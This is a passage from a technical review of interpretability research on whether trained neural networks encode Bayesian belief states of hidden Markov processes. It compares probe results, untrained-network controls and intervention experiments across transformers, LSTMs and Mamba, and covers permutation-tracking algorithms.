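FRDN is the exception. It has only two symbols, a and b, so the forecast for the next symbol is a single number. After an a and two b's, the probability of another b is 0.25, and after an a and five b's it is 0.24. But if that b appears, the probability of yet another is 0.92 in the first case and 0.71 in the second. The regression recovered FRDN's belief vectors from the activations of all four architectures, so the activations contained more than the next-symbol forecast.

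That extra information may be simple. Every a resets the belief to the same vector, so after the first a the belief depends only on the number of b's since the last a. Sequences of up to eight symbols can produce at most 16 different beliefs. A network that only counts b's could give each count its own direction, and a regression on at least 256 numbers could then map those directions to any belief vectors. The random networks fit poorly, which shows that training produced the necessary distinctions, but this doesn't show that the trained networks perform quantum arithmetic.

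Riechers and colleagues also tested whether the networks had instead learned a finite classical approximation, a model that forecasts from only the last three symbols. For the Bloch Walk, this model has 64 states, one for each triple of symbols, to match the 64 numbers in a layer. They mapped the activations to the true beliefs and to the approximation's beliefs, then compared the angles between pairs of decoded vectors with the correct angles. For the true beliefs, the R² was between 0.99 and 1.00 on Mess3, the Bloch Walk and the Moon process, in both the transformer and the LSTM. For the approximation, it was between 0.42 and 0.56 on the Bloch Walk and 0.36 on the Moon process.

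This comparison rules out the possibility that the networks keep a linearly readable table of the last three symbols, but it does not show that they represent quantum descriptions rather than classical ones in general. A large enough HMM can approximate the Bloch Walk as closely as desired, and a fixed linear map would turn its belief state into nearly the same x and z. The shorter vector is always easier to read out linearly, because it is a linear summary of any longer vector that predicts equally well. The networks probably kept the few numbers that matter for predicting future symbols and discarded much of the rest.

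### How far recurrence settles the algorithm

Joining the activations of all layers into one vector is easier to justify in a recurrent network than in a transformer. For RRXOR, the joined vector was a problem because no later part of the transformer reads all the layers of one position at once. In a recurrent network, each layer passes its activation to its own next step, so the network carries the joined vector forward, along with a separate memory cell if it is an LSTM. If the belief is in that vector, the network has it available when the next symbol arrives.

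The recursive reading of the two-stage hypothesis is also more plausible here, since a recurrent network computes each activation from the previous one. But instead of updating a belief, the network could store all eight symbols in its 256 numbers and recompute the belief from them at each step. Distinguishing these two methods would take more than a probe. Resetting the encoded belief partway through a sequence would work, but Riechers and colleagues did not intervene on their networks.

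*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) points out that Shai and colleagues had not tested their decoded directions causally either. It recommends Mess3 for such tests because the correct output for any belief can be computed exactly. It also argues that unregularized probes favor features that do not respond properly to intervention. Riechers and colleagues regularized their regression only lightly, at most ignoring directions whose singular values were less than a thousandth of the largest.

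### A new process in every sequence

A second comparison of architectures reached the opposite conclusion about LSTMs. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, first posted in December 2025 and later extended to recurrent networks, uses "wind tunnels", which are tasks where the exact Bayesian answer is known at every step and there are far too many possible problems to memorize.

In the HMM task, every sequence comes from a new process with five latent states and five symbols. A header of ten tokens encodes its transition and emission probabilities, and then the symbols begin. The researchers compared the entropy of the network's output with the entropy of the exact belief state. Entropy measures uncertainty, and here it ranges from 0 bits for certainty to 2.32 bits when all five states are equally likely. They trained on 20 steps and also tested on longer sequences. The average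 errors, in bits, were:

| Network | 20 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000075 | 0.0125 | 0.0288 |
| Transformer without attention in its top two layers | 0.0016 | 0.555 | 1.79 |
| MLP | 0.409 | about 0.40 | 0.402 |

The full transformer was extremely accurate at the training length of 20 steps. The paper describes a smooth increase in error beyond that length, with no break, but the average errors imply a rather abrupt change. If each output depends only on earlier tokens, the first 20 steps have the same errors in a long sequence as in a short one. The average error must then be about 0.037 bits over steps 21 to 30, roughly 500 times that of the first 20 steps, and about 0.053 bits over steps 31 to 50. These errors are still small compared with the MLP's.

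The paper attributes the increase to accumulated numerical drift. A filter's earlier errors tend to fade as new evidence arrives, so drift is not an obvious explanation. Another possible cause is the transformer's learned position vectors, since those for positions never reached in training would not have been adjusted.

The transformer without late attention had an error of only 0.0016 bits at the training length, but it did much worse than the MLP on 50-step sequences. A close match to the exact belief at one length is therefore weak evidence about how the network achieved it.

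The researchers also renumbered the latent states at random and found that the transformer's errors did not change. They take this as evidence that the transformer is filtering rather than relying on associations with particular state numbers. But they had drawn the training processes from a distribution that treats all five states alike, so a renumbered process is as typical of the training data as the original.

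### Transformers, Mamba and LSTMs compared

For the comparison with recurrent networks, the researchers added Mamba, a state-space network. Like other recurrent networks, it carries a summary of the past from step to step, but the current input determines the coefficients of each update. They also used two other tasks. In the mapping task, the network sees pairs from a random one-to-one mapping of 20 items and predicts the partner of a new item. The best forecast gives equal probability to every item that has not yet appeared as a partner. In the recall task, the network sees 64 pairs and must return the partner of one of them. The results were as follows, with errors in bits:

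| Network | Mapping error | HMM error | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

The HMM figures for Mamba and the LSTM are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations of 0.009 and 0.003, so chance cannot explain the gap between them. Mamba's lead over the transformer is much less meaningful. The transformer in this comparison had an error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times that of the almost equally large transformer in the previous table. The paper's explanation is that the earlier transformer was optimized for the task. If tuning can make that much difference, a factor of two between architectures is weak evidence of a difference in the architectures themselves.

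The MLP's failure is hard to interpret because the paper describes the network's input inconsistently. In one passage the MLP receives all previous tokens at every step, and in another it processes each position independently. If it processed positions independently, it could not have seen the header or the earlier symbols, and no network could have succeeded without them.

### The training target

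*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* describes the networks' target at each step of the HMM task as the next observation in one passage and as the belief about the current latent state in another. The two tasks have different correct entropies. In the two-state process, after a single A, the belief about the state has an entropy of 0.72 bits, while the forecast for the next symbol has an entropy of 0.94 bits.

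The networks almost certainly learned to output beliefs about the latent state, which fits the second description. The paper defines the exact entropy as that of the belief state, and a network that output next-symbol forecasts could not match it to within 0.0001 bits. The errors would not make sense even if the paper had used the forecast's entropy instead. In random processes of this kind, the next symbol is so hard to predict that always giving equal probabilities would miss the correct entropy by only about 0.1 bits, while the LSTM and the MLP missed by 0.4 bits.

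This matters for the two-stage hypothesis, which is about networks trained only to predict observations. Simplex stresses that its networks were trained on the emitted symbols and never on the states or beliefs. The wind-tunnel networks, like the transformer that Akram and Vikalo trained to output the latent state, had a training target that contained the answer. The wind-tunnel results show that transformers and Mamba can learn to compute exact beliefs, but not that prediction alone leads them to do so. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) nevertheless cites the HMM experiment to support the view that filtering emerges as a byproduct of next-token prediction. The mapping task does train networks on real predictions, but it only requires them to remember which items have already appeared.

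The training target also explains why Mamba's final activations form five clusters, one for each latent state. Position within a cluster reflects how certain the belief is. Mamba learns to give probabilities for the five states, so its final activations must separate according to the most likely state for its output head to tell the states apart. The researchers conclude that Mamba discovered the five corners of the belief space, but the clusters would be better evidence for this if the network had only been trained to predict symbols.

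The paper reports an R² of 0.004 for the LSTM and 0.40 for Mamba. The probe's target was the entropy of the belief, a single number for the observer's uncertainty, rather than the belief itself. A network can therefore encode the belief perfectly and still score zero. In the two-state process, beliefs of 0.1 and 0.9 in state a have the same entropy, so no linear function of the belief explains any of the variance in entropy. Mamba scored only 0.40 even though its outputs were nearly correct, which shows that the score is only loosely related to output accuracy. The LSTM's incorrect output is better evidence that it lacked the belief.

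A single direction also accounted for 92% of the variance in the LSTM's activations, compared with 22% in Mamba's. The researchers interpret this as a collapse of the multidimensional belief, which is consistent with the LSTM's failure but does not explain it.

### Why LSTMs pass one test and fail the other

The two studies gave the LSTM different problems. Riechers and colleagues trained each network on one fixed process, so its weights could store the transition and emission probabilities. At each step, the LSTM only had to apply the same update rule to a new symbol. In the wind tunnel, the probabilities change with every sequence. The LSTM has to retain the header's 40 independent numbers, look up the emission probabilities for each new symbol, and multiply its belief by a matrix specific to that sequence.

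*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* attributes the failure to a lack of "belief transport", the ability to move a belief forward through the transition probabilities. This is unlikely to be a general explanation, because the activations of Riechers and colleagues' LSTM matched the correct, changing beliefs on all four processes. The LSTM more likely failed because it could not retrieve information from the header. The HMM task requires this, and the LSTM scored no better than chance on the recall task, which requires similar retrieval.

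The size of the LSTM's error suggests the same thing. The latent states are numbered arbitrarily, so the best output for a network that ignores the header is always 20% for each state. By a rough calculation, that output has an average error of 0.4 to 0.5 bits. The LSTM's error was 0.41 and the MLP's was 0.40, so quite possibly neither learned to use the header at all.

Dalal and colleagues found that even transformers can have difficulty with headers. They tested whether a transformer could recognize that a mapping shifts every item by the same amount around a cycle of 16. Its entropy error was 0.12 bits when the tokens were ordinary numbers, but 1.28 bits when each token's meaning changed from sequence to sequence and a header gave the meanings. The transformer succeeded again when the tokens were just as arbitrary but kept the same meanings throughout training.

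In separate tests, a transformer learned to decode such a header with 100% accuracy. When it had to decode the header and then do arithmetic with the result, its accuracy was only 18.6%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The difficulty was in combining the two steps, and an LSTM in the HMM task has to do the same kind of combining at every symbol.

Mamba complicates this explanation because it also has to carry the header forward, yet it succeeded, so recurrence alone is not the obstacle. In *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) conjecture that the crucial feature is content-based routing, in which the content of the input controls what information moves where. They propose this to explain why transformers and Mamba develop Bayesian geometry and LSTMs do not. As a general claim, it conflicts with the belief vectors that Riechers and colleagues decoded from LSTMs,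 but it could still be right about processes that a network first encounters in its input.

Even then, it is not obvious why the LSTM should be at a disadvantage. Its gates depend on both its previous activation and the current input, so they too can respond to content. The paper on the wind tunnels limits its claim to what the LSTM learned under one training procedure, and notes that special initialization has considerably improved Mamba's ability to copy. Training the same LSTM on the same task, but with one HMM for all sequences, would help to separate these explanations. If the header is the problem, the error should fall from 0.41 bits to almost zero.

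Studies that trained networks only on observations have found a similar ranking of architectures, so the unusual training target probably doesn't explain the ranking. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) used an LSTM and a two-layer transformer as baselines for predicting HMM sequences. The transformer did better, but the accuracy of both was unstable across context lengths.

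*Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) compared Mamba with a transformer on text from an HMM with 50 latent topics and an alphabet of 100 characters. Mamba's accuracy stayed high beyond 200 characters, while the transformer's peaked and then declined. The paper attributes this to the transformer averaging over its context, which mixes old topics with the current one, whereas Mamba can discard outdated information. In *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), a single-layer Mamba learned the best predictor for Markov chains, in which the states are visible but the transition probabilities are not given. A one-layer transformer could not, and deeper transformers still did not get as close to the best possible loss as Mamba did.

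## An untrained transformer as the control

Riechers and colleagues decoded beliefs well from trained networks but poorly from networks with random weights. In a newer study, *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) ran the same control on small transformers, but found that a linear probe recovered the belief state about as well before training as after it.

### Three levels of observability

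All of his processes have the same four latent states, six symbols and transition probabilities, and differ only in how much the symbols reveal about the state. At easy observability, three of the states each emit a characteristic symbol at least 72% of the time. At medium observability, these probabilities fall to between 35% and 65%. At hard observability, no state emits any symbol more than a quarter of the time.

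Abdullah X trained five transformers at each level, 15 in all, from different random seeds. Each had two layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers, and learned to predict the next symbol by training on 1,200 sequences of 40 symbols. He stopped training each network once its loss came within 0.02 nats per symbol of the exact filter's (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and all 15 reached this threshold.

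At hard observability, a network could pass the threshold while ignoring its input, because even an observer who knew the true latent state would forecast only 0.019 nats better than one who always gave each symbol its overall frequency. The average excess loss of the hard-level networks was 0.0190 nats, so they forecast no better than those fixed frequencies. At the other two levels, the networks must have used recent symbols, because the latest symbol alone improves the forecast by about 0.10 nats at easy observability and 0.04 at medium.

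### Beliefs decoded without training

The probe's target was the belief about which state will emit the next symbol, given the symbols so far. On held-out sequences from the trained networks, it reached an R² of 0.925 at easy observability, 0.849 at medium and 0.777 at hard.

Abdullah X then applied the same probe to an untrained transformer with the same architecture. He also fitted a regression directly to the last four symbols, with no network at all. The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the decoded belief and the exact one, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical:

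| Observability | Trained | Untrained | Last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hard | 0.00294 | 0.00293 | 0.000401 |

Training made no reliable difference at any observability level. With only five seeds per level, the comparison could have missed a small benefit, but such a benefit could not account for much of the R². The regression on four symbols had the lowest error at every level. Its error was less than half that of the trained networks at medium observability and about a seventh of theirs at hard observability.

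### How random weights preserve recent symbols

Before training, the six symbols have random embeddings, but six random vectors in 64 dimensions almost never coincide. The embeddings stay in the residual stream because later layers only add to it. A regression can therefore identify the last symbol and fit a separate belief to each of the six.

Attention adds information about older symbols. With random weights, its scores are usually similar, so it averages the positions so far almost equally. This average roughly records how often each symbol has occurred. The random nonlinear layers mix these quantities, which gives the regression more combinations to use.

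Abdullah X fitted the regression to 480 sequences, or about 19,000 positions, each labeled with the exact belief. The regression could learn from these labels how much each symbol should change the belief, even though the transformer had learned nothing. This is especially easy at hard observability, where each symbol is such weak evidence that the belief is close to a sum of separate contributions, as in the formula that Piotrowski and colleagues derived for attention.

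Engineers use the same principle deliberately in reservoir computing, where a recurrent network keeps its random weights and only a linear readout is trained (*Deep Randomized Neural Networks*, 2020). The random part expands the history of inputs into many dimensions, where a linear map can solve problems that it could not solve on the raw inputs. *Discrete-time signatures and randomness in reservoir computing* (Cuchiero, Gonon and colleagues, 2020) proved that a suitably constructed random system can approximate any filter with fading memory, in which old inputs gradually lose their influence. Only the linear readout has to change from one filter to another.

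An untrained recurrent network with a probe is essentially a reservoir computer. If the network is large enough, the probe may reproduce the classical filter almost exactly, so even a perfect score need not result from training the network.

Other measurements can still distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* compares random MLPs with MLPs trained to recover latent quantities. Once the networks were wide enough, a probe decoded those quantities equally well from both. The paper then reverses the regression, predicting the activations from the latent quantities. The quantities explained nearly all the variance in the activations of networks trained with a penalty on large weights, but much less in the random ones. A reverse regression on Abdullah X's transformers would show whether training had increased the share of activation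 variance that the belief explains, even though it had not made the belief easier to decode.

### Recovering the transitions

Abdullah X also tested whether the activations move between distinct regions the way the process moves between latent states. He sorted the activations into four clusters with K-means, which groups vectors by distance. He then matched each cluster to a latent state and counted how often each cluster followed each of the others in held-out sequences.

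The table below compares these counts with the true transition probabilities, again using KL divergence. Treating every transition as equally likely would give an error of 0.37. The shuffled control uses the cluster labels in random order.

| Observability | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

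At easy observability, the untrained network again did about as well as the trained ones. At medium observability, training reduced the error for all five seeds, by 0.049 on average (p = 0.009). At hard observability, neither the trained networks nor the untrained one did better than chance. Abdullah X regards the medium result as the clearest evidence that the networks had learned something about the dynamics.

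However, the clusters may simply record the latest symbol. At easy observability, suppose we label each position "state 1" if the latest symbol was 1 or 2, "state 2" after a 3, "state 3" after a 4, and "state 4" after a 5 or 6. At medium observability, 4 and 6 are better assigned to state 3, leaving only 5 for state 4. We can calculate from the process's probabilities how well these labels would do:

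| Measure | Easy: clusters | Easy: latest symbol | Medium: clusters | Medium: latest symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition error | 0.114 | 0.10 | 0.221 | 0.17 |
| Agreement with true state | 49% | 51% | 43% | 45% |
| Value of the previous label for predicting the next (nats) | 0.104 | 0.10 | 0.032 | 0.04 |

The latest symbol gives a lower transition error than the trained networks' clusters at both levels of observability. At the easy level, the symbol and the clusters are also so close on the other two measures that the clusters are probably little more than groups of symbols.

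This would also explain why training helped only at medium observability. At the easy level, three symbols make up 77% of each sequence, and each is typical of a different state. K-means will tend to give these common symbols their own clusters even when their vectors are random. At the medium level, the six symbols are closer to equally common, so with random vectors K-means may merge symbols that indicate different states. Training probably moved the vectors of symbols with similar implications closer together.

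Abdullah X did include a control that applied K-means to the last four symbols, but its errors were 1.03 at easy observability and 0.96 at medium, far worse than chance. K-means can group these four-symbol histories by the symbol from three steps back as easily as by the latest one, so transitions between clusters need not match those between latent states. The control's high errors reflect this grouping and don't show that the networks represented more than the recent symbols.

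He repeated the transition analysis with a second set of transition probabilities and found the same decline from easy to hard observability. The error at hard observability was 0.466, worse than the 0.408 for random labels. He does not report an untrained control for these runs.

### Swapping activations and forcing states

Two interventions tested whether the clusters matter for the forecast. In the first, Abdullah X replaced an activation with one from another sequence and measured how much the forecast changed. The replacement activation came from either the same cluster or a different one.

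In the second, called state forcing, he replaced the activation at position 12 with the average activation of a cluster. He then compared the forecast with the correct one for a process known to be in the matching latent state. All the figures are KL divergences:

| Observability | Change after swap, same cluster | Change after swap, different cluster | Error without forcing | Error after forcing, correct cluster | Error after forcing, wrong cluster |
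|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.0087 | 0.2356 | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Medium | 0.0073 | 0.0795 | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Hard | 0.0010 | 0.0030 | 0.0393 | 0.0223 | 0.0228 |

At easy observability, a donor from a different cluster changed the forecast 27 times as much as one from the same cluster. The ratio fell to 11 at medium observability and 3 at hard. At easy and medium observability, forcing the correct state more than halved the error, while forcing a wrong one made it slightly or considerably worse. At hard observability, forcing either one improved the forecast almost equally.

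These results are weaker evidence for the causal reading than they may seem. The swaps replace the whole activation, apparently at the output of the second and last layer. Only the output head comes after that point, so each swap gives one sequence the forecast of another. The swaps then show that sequences in the same cluster have similar forecasts, which would also be true if the network used only the latest symbol.

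The forcing results also match that simpler explanation. A network that knew only the latest symbol and made the best possible forecast from it would have an error after forcing of about 0.32 at easy observability and 0.17 at medium, averaged equally over the four target states. The trained networks had errors of 0.323 and 0.188. The error does not reach zero because even the average activation of the correct cluster encodes an uncertain belief, while the target forecast assumes certainty about the state.

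A better test would intervene before the last layer and change only the part of the activation that encodes older symbols. If the network combines several symbols into a belief, its forecast should change by the amount Bayes' rule predicts, even though the latest symbol stays the same.

### Why random networks fit badly in other studies

Part of the apparent contradiction between the results of Riechers and colleagues and those of Abdullah X comes from how they measured error. For Mess3, the latest symbol alone gives an R² of about 0.83. A random network preserves that symbol, so its R² should be at least about that high. Riechers and colleagues compared typical errors, and by that measure a random network with an R² of 0.83 does poorly against a trained one above 0.99, but would do much better against a trained one at 0.85 or 0.925. The random networks in the two studies may therefore have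 been similarly decodable, while the trained ones were very different.

Another possible explanation is that the processes lose information about past states at different rates. In Abdullah X's main process, random changes of state shrink even the slowest-fading trace of an old state to about 65% of its size at each step, which leaves 17% after four steps. In Mess3, that trace shrinks to 85% at each step, which leaves 52% after four. The faster fading in his process helps to explain why four symbols were enough in his study.

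But memory alone cannot be the explanation, because random networks also fit badly on the Bloch Walk, where a symbol's average effect almost vanishes after one step. A regression there needs the right combinations of symbols. A random network probably preserves individual symbols well but provides those combinations only by chance. So untrained networks should do best when the belief is roughly a sum of separate contributions from a few recent symbols.

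The choice of layers would, if anything, have produced the opposite pattern. Riechers and colleagues joined the activations of four layers, so their regression had 256 inputs, compared with 64 in Abdullah X's study. Their sequences were also only eight symbols long, so attention with random weights averaged over fewer positions. Both differences should have made beliefs easier to decode from their random networks.

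The largest difference is the length of training. Abdullah X trained his networks on 1,200 sequences in batches of 256, which gives five weight updates per pass through the data. He trained them for 6 to 30 passes, or 30 to 150 updates in total. Most of Riechers and colleagues' networks received four million updates. In their experiments on the Bloch Walk, the probe's error fell rapidly over the first 20 to 40 training epochs, or 4,000 to 8,000 updates. Shai and colleagues, who saw the belief geometry emerge gradually, trained for a million epochs on newly generated sequences.

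Abdullah X used a learning rate three times that of Riechers and colleagues, but this cannot make up for making more than ten thousand times fewer updates. Training probably stopped after his networks had learned which symbols are common and what the latest symbol implies, but before they had learned to combine it with older ones. The regression on four symbols shows that there was more to learn, at least at medium observability.

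Training the same 15 networks for longer would test this explanation. If the explanation is right, their error should fall below that of the four-symbol regression, while the untrained control would stay the same. If their error did not fall that far, the difference between the studies would have to come from the processes themselves.

### Molecules and industrial faults

Short training can't explain every case in which an untrained network does as well as a trained one. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, studied SynFlowNet, which builds molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients and documented chemical reactions. Its training rewarded molecules with high drug-likeness, a score computed from properties such as size and polarity.

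The researchers ran 32,054 molecules through the trained network and through an untrained one with the same architecture, and probed both for 11 chemical properties. The trained network's advantage never exceeded 0.036. For drug-likeness, which training had rewarded, the R² was 0.586 with training and 0.581 without. Only the trained network generates high-scoring molecules, so training changed something that the probes did not detect.

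Unlike a latent state, these properties follow from the molecule's structure, which the network receives as input. A random network only has to preserve enough of that structure for the probe to calculate the properties. A S and colleagues tested only one random initialization, but their conclusion doesn't depend on small differences between initializations.

How much training improves probe results can also depend on the architecture. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) examines networks that classify events recorded by particle detectors. Probes on networks with random weights did much better than a naive classifier. Training improved the results further, but more for ResNet than for PointNet, which was already especially effective with random weights on one of the tasks. An untrained control for one architecture therefore doesn't reliably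 show how much training adds in another.

The industrial case is closer to the problem of inferring a latent state. *FactoryBench* (2026) tests AI models on sensor data from industrial robots, some recorded while the robot had a fault. The researchers ran these data through Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, and probed its activations for whether there was a fault and which of six types it was. They also probed the same architecture with random weights, and fitted a classifier to simple statistics of the signals, such as each sensor's mean and maximum. The accuracies were:

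| Quantity | Trained | Untrained | Signal statistics | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Fault type | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

When the researchers asked the model directly whether there was a fault, it answered yes every time and was right in only 37% of cases. The controls show that pretraining was not needed to make information about faults available to the probe, so the probe's score of 0.83 does not establish that the model had learned to recognize faults but could not report them.

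The results for fault type show why both controls are useful. The trained model's activations raise the accuracy to 0.49, from 0.30 with signal statistics alone, but the untrained network does at least as well. The gain therefore probably comes from the way the architecture expands its input, and without the untrained network as a control, it could have been mistaken for learning. The test sets contained at most 151 examples, and the uncertainty ranges for the trained and untrained networks overlapped heavily, so pretraining could still have had a small effect in either direction.

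## Tracking permutations: two algorithms, one decodable state

Abdullah X's regression on four symbols did well because older symbols hardly mattered. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) uses a task in which every observation matters. A model reads a series of actions that each rearrange a few objects, and gives the objects' order after each one.

The latent state is the current order. There is no noise and the starting order is fixed, so the actions determine the state, and the only question is how the model computes it. If the actions are random, a window of recent actions gives no information about the current order, because missing even one action leaves every order equally likely.

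Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 actions for three objects, which have 6 possible orders, and another million for five objects, which have 120. An action could be any rearrangement, including ones that move more than two objects. In most experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer pretrained on ordinary text. They also used GPT-2 and other sizes of Pythia, starting from either pretrained or random weights.

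Like the wind-tunnel networks, these models were trained on the latent state itself, which here is the correct order after each action. A probe of the last layer should therefore recover the order in any model that solves the task, because the output head is already a linear classifier for it.

### Updating the order step by step

Suppose three objects start in the order ABC and the model reads four actions:

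| Action | Effect | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap the first two objects | BAC |
| 2 | Swap the last two objects | BCA |
| 3 | Move the first object to the end | CAB |
| 4 | Swap the first two objects | ACB |

The table follows the step-by-step method, which keeps the current order and applies each new action to it, as a filter's recursion does with its estimate and each new observation. As with the Kalman recursion, each update in a transformer needs its own layer, so twelve layers could handle only the first 13 of the 100 actions (the first action needs no update).

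### Combining neighboring actions in a tree

A model can also combine neighboring actions before it has computed the order of the objects they will act on. Actions 1 and 2 together move the first object to the end. Actions 3 and 4 together swap the first and last objects. Applying these two combined actions to ABC gives BCA and then ACB, the same answer as before.

Four actions take two rounds of combining, eight take three, and 100 take seven. Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm because it relies on the result being the same however the actions are grouped. A transformer can run it at all positions at once. After one layer, each position contains the combined effect of its own action and the one before it. After two layers, it contains the combined effect of the last four actions, and so on.

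*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) had proved that a transformer can use such a tree to simulate any finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states, whose next state depends on its current state and the input. In the proof, attention selects which pairs of functions to combine, and the feed-forward networks combine them.

The tree does not carry an estimate forward from each action to the next. After one layer, position 4 contains the instruction "swap the first and last objects" rather than an order. The second layer applies this instruction to the order after action 2 and never uses the order after action 3. If a researcher changed the encoding of that order, the answer at position 4 would stay the same, whereas a step-by-step update would carry the change forward.

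### Computing parity first

Any rearrangement can be made by swapping two objects at a time. The number of swaps may vary, but for a given rearrangement it is always even or always odd, a property called parity. Moving the first of three objects to the end takes two swaps, so action 3 is even, while the other three actions are odd. Three odd actions make the final order odd, which leaves only BAC, ACB and CBA as possibilities.

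Parity is easier to compute than the order because it depends only on the number of odd actions, not their sequence. A transformer can compute it with a fixed number of layers for any input length. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2026) prove that at least two layers are needed, and give a four-layer construction that avoids several impractical assumptions of earlier constructions.

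Three orders remain, and the model has to identify the correct one. Li and colleagues found that it uses another tree to do this, but they don't specify the rule for combining the remaining information, and the rule seems to vary between models. One possible rule treats every action as an optional swap of the first two objects followed by 0, 1 or 2 rotations, where a rotation moves the first object to the end. The four actions then have rotation numbers 0, 1, 1 and 0.

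To combine two neighboring stretches of actions, the model adds their rotation numbers, but first reverses the sign of the earlier number if the later stretch is odd. (A swap reverses the direction of any rotations before it.) Three rotations cancel out, so −1 is the same as 2. The calculation is:

Actions 1 and 2: −0 + 1 = 1

Actions 3 and 4: −1 + 0 = −1, which is the same as 2

All four actions: −1 + 2 = 1

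The final order is odd and has rotation number 1. Swapping the first two objects of ABC and rotating once gives ACB, as before. Li and colleagues call this method the parity-associative algorithm.

For three objects, a model that had computed all the parities could add up the rotation numbers all at once, without a tree, so a fixed number of layers would be enough for the whole task. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model learned this fully parallel method.

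### Telling the algorithms apart

Li and colleagues worked out what probes should find at each layer under each algorithm. They then fitted linear probes for the order and its parity to the activation at the last position of a sequence. The predictions were:

| Algorithm | Sequence length at which the order is decodable | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | Grows by one action per layer | Decodable along with the order, or not at all |
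| Tree | Doubles with each layer | Decodable along with the order, or not at all |
| Parity, then tree | Doubles with each layer | Decodable at all lengths after a few layers |
| Fully parallel | All lengths after a few layers | Decodable at all lengths after a few layers |

In every model, the probe's accuracy for the order rose roughly exponentially with depth, which is consistent with only the two tree-based algorithms. Parity divided the models into two groups, and in one group it became decodable in the early layers. Around the second layer of these models, the order probe gave the correct order a probability of one third. Three orders share each parity, so this is the probability expected if the activation contains only the parity.

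In the other group, parity was decodable only at the last layer or not at all. A linear probe can sometimes decode the order but not its parity, even though the order determines the parity. For example, if the activations for the six orders form a hexagon in which odd and even orders alternate, a linear classifier can pick out each corner, but no straight line separates the odd corners from the even ones.

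A probe for the order succeeds at the last layer in both groups, so it can't distinguish them. A parity probe at that layer isn't reliable either, because some models that use the plain tree also encode parity linearly there. The difference shows up reliably only in the earlier layers.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that probing only the last layer can miss large differences between architectures. He trained four-layer transformers, Mamba networks, LSTMs and GRUs on a version of the three-object task with only two actions, a swap and a rotation. In all of them, the order of the objects was most decodable at the last layer. But in the transformer it became gradually more decodable with each layer, while in the other networks it stayed hard to decode until the last layer.

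### Restoring part of a computation

To test which activations the models used, Li and colleagues ran them on pairs of sequences, an original and an altered version that differed only in the first action. While a model processed the altered sequence, they replaced the activations at the first few positions of one layer with those from the original. They then checked whether the model returned to its original answer.

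Under the tree algorithm, restoring position 1 after the first layer should have no effect in the four-action example, because position 4 gets its information about action 1 from position 2. With each further layer, the number of positions that must be restored should roughly double under the tree algorithm but grow by only one under step-by-step updating. The patterns in the trained models matched the doubling.

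The same intervention also separated the two groups. Suppose the altered sequence starts by moving the first object to the end, instead of swapping the first two. Its answer is CAB, which is even, while the original answer is ACB, which is odd. If the last position has already computed the altered sequence's parity, restoring earlier positions can't correct the parity. Restoring them can still correct the rotation number. A model that used the rule above would then answer BCA, the even order with rotation number 1, which is wrong for both sequences.

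Li and colleagues found errors of this kind in the models with early parity. Restoring activations in the middle layers produced answers with the wrong parity. When the altered action had the same parity as the original, these models behaved like those with the plain tree. The intervention placed the parity computation around layers 3 to 5, slightly later than the probe did, so the exact layer is uncertain.

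These errors are stronger evidence than the probe scores because they show that the model uses parity separately from the rest of the order. The probes and interventions also sorted the models into the same two groups every time. But Li and colleagues describe their tests as "necessary, but not sufficient" for each algorithm, and the models may use features that neither algorithm includes.

Deleting a probe's direction would have been less informative. When Jiang did this, a new probe fitted to the remaining activation was as accurate as the original in every case he checked. On the three-object task and a simpler parity task, deleting one direction reduced the networks' own accuracy by at most 4.9%. He then deleted many more directions, up to 100 of 128. On the three-object task, this removed between 85% and 98% of the accuracy above chance, while deleting equally many random directions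 removed at most 4%.

### Longer sequences and attention

The two groups also failed differently on long sequences. Li and colleagues measured the sequence length at which accuracy fell below 98%. In models with the plain tree, accuracy for the order and its parity fell below 98% at the same length. In models with early parity, accuracy for the order fell below 98% at a shorter length than accuracy for the parity. The models with the plain tree generally handled longer sequences.

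As further evidence, some heads in the early layers of the models with early parity attended mainly to odd actions. For three objects, the clearest such head gave significantly more attention to odd actions than to even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. In the plain-tree models, no head did so at more than about 3% of lengths. Their strongest attention links formed a rough tree, with later layers attending further back in the sequence.

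### Why a model learns one algorithm or the other

Architecture and starting weights had the most influence on which algorithm a model learned, while model size had little. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms. Pythia models usually learned the plain tree method if they were pretrained and the parity method if they started from random weights. Models with the same architecture and starting weights sometimes learned different algorithms because the training data came in a different order.

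The difference appeared early in training. Models that ended up with the parity method learned the parity for all 100 actions and only then learned the order. The other models improved at both at the same time.

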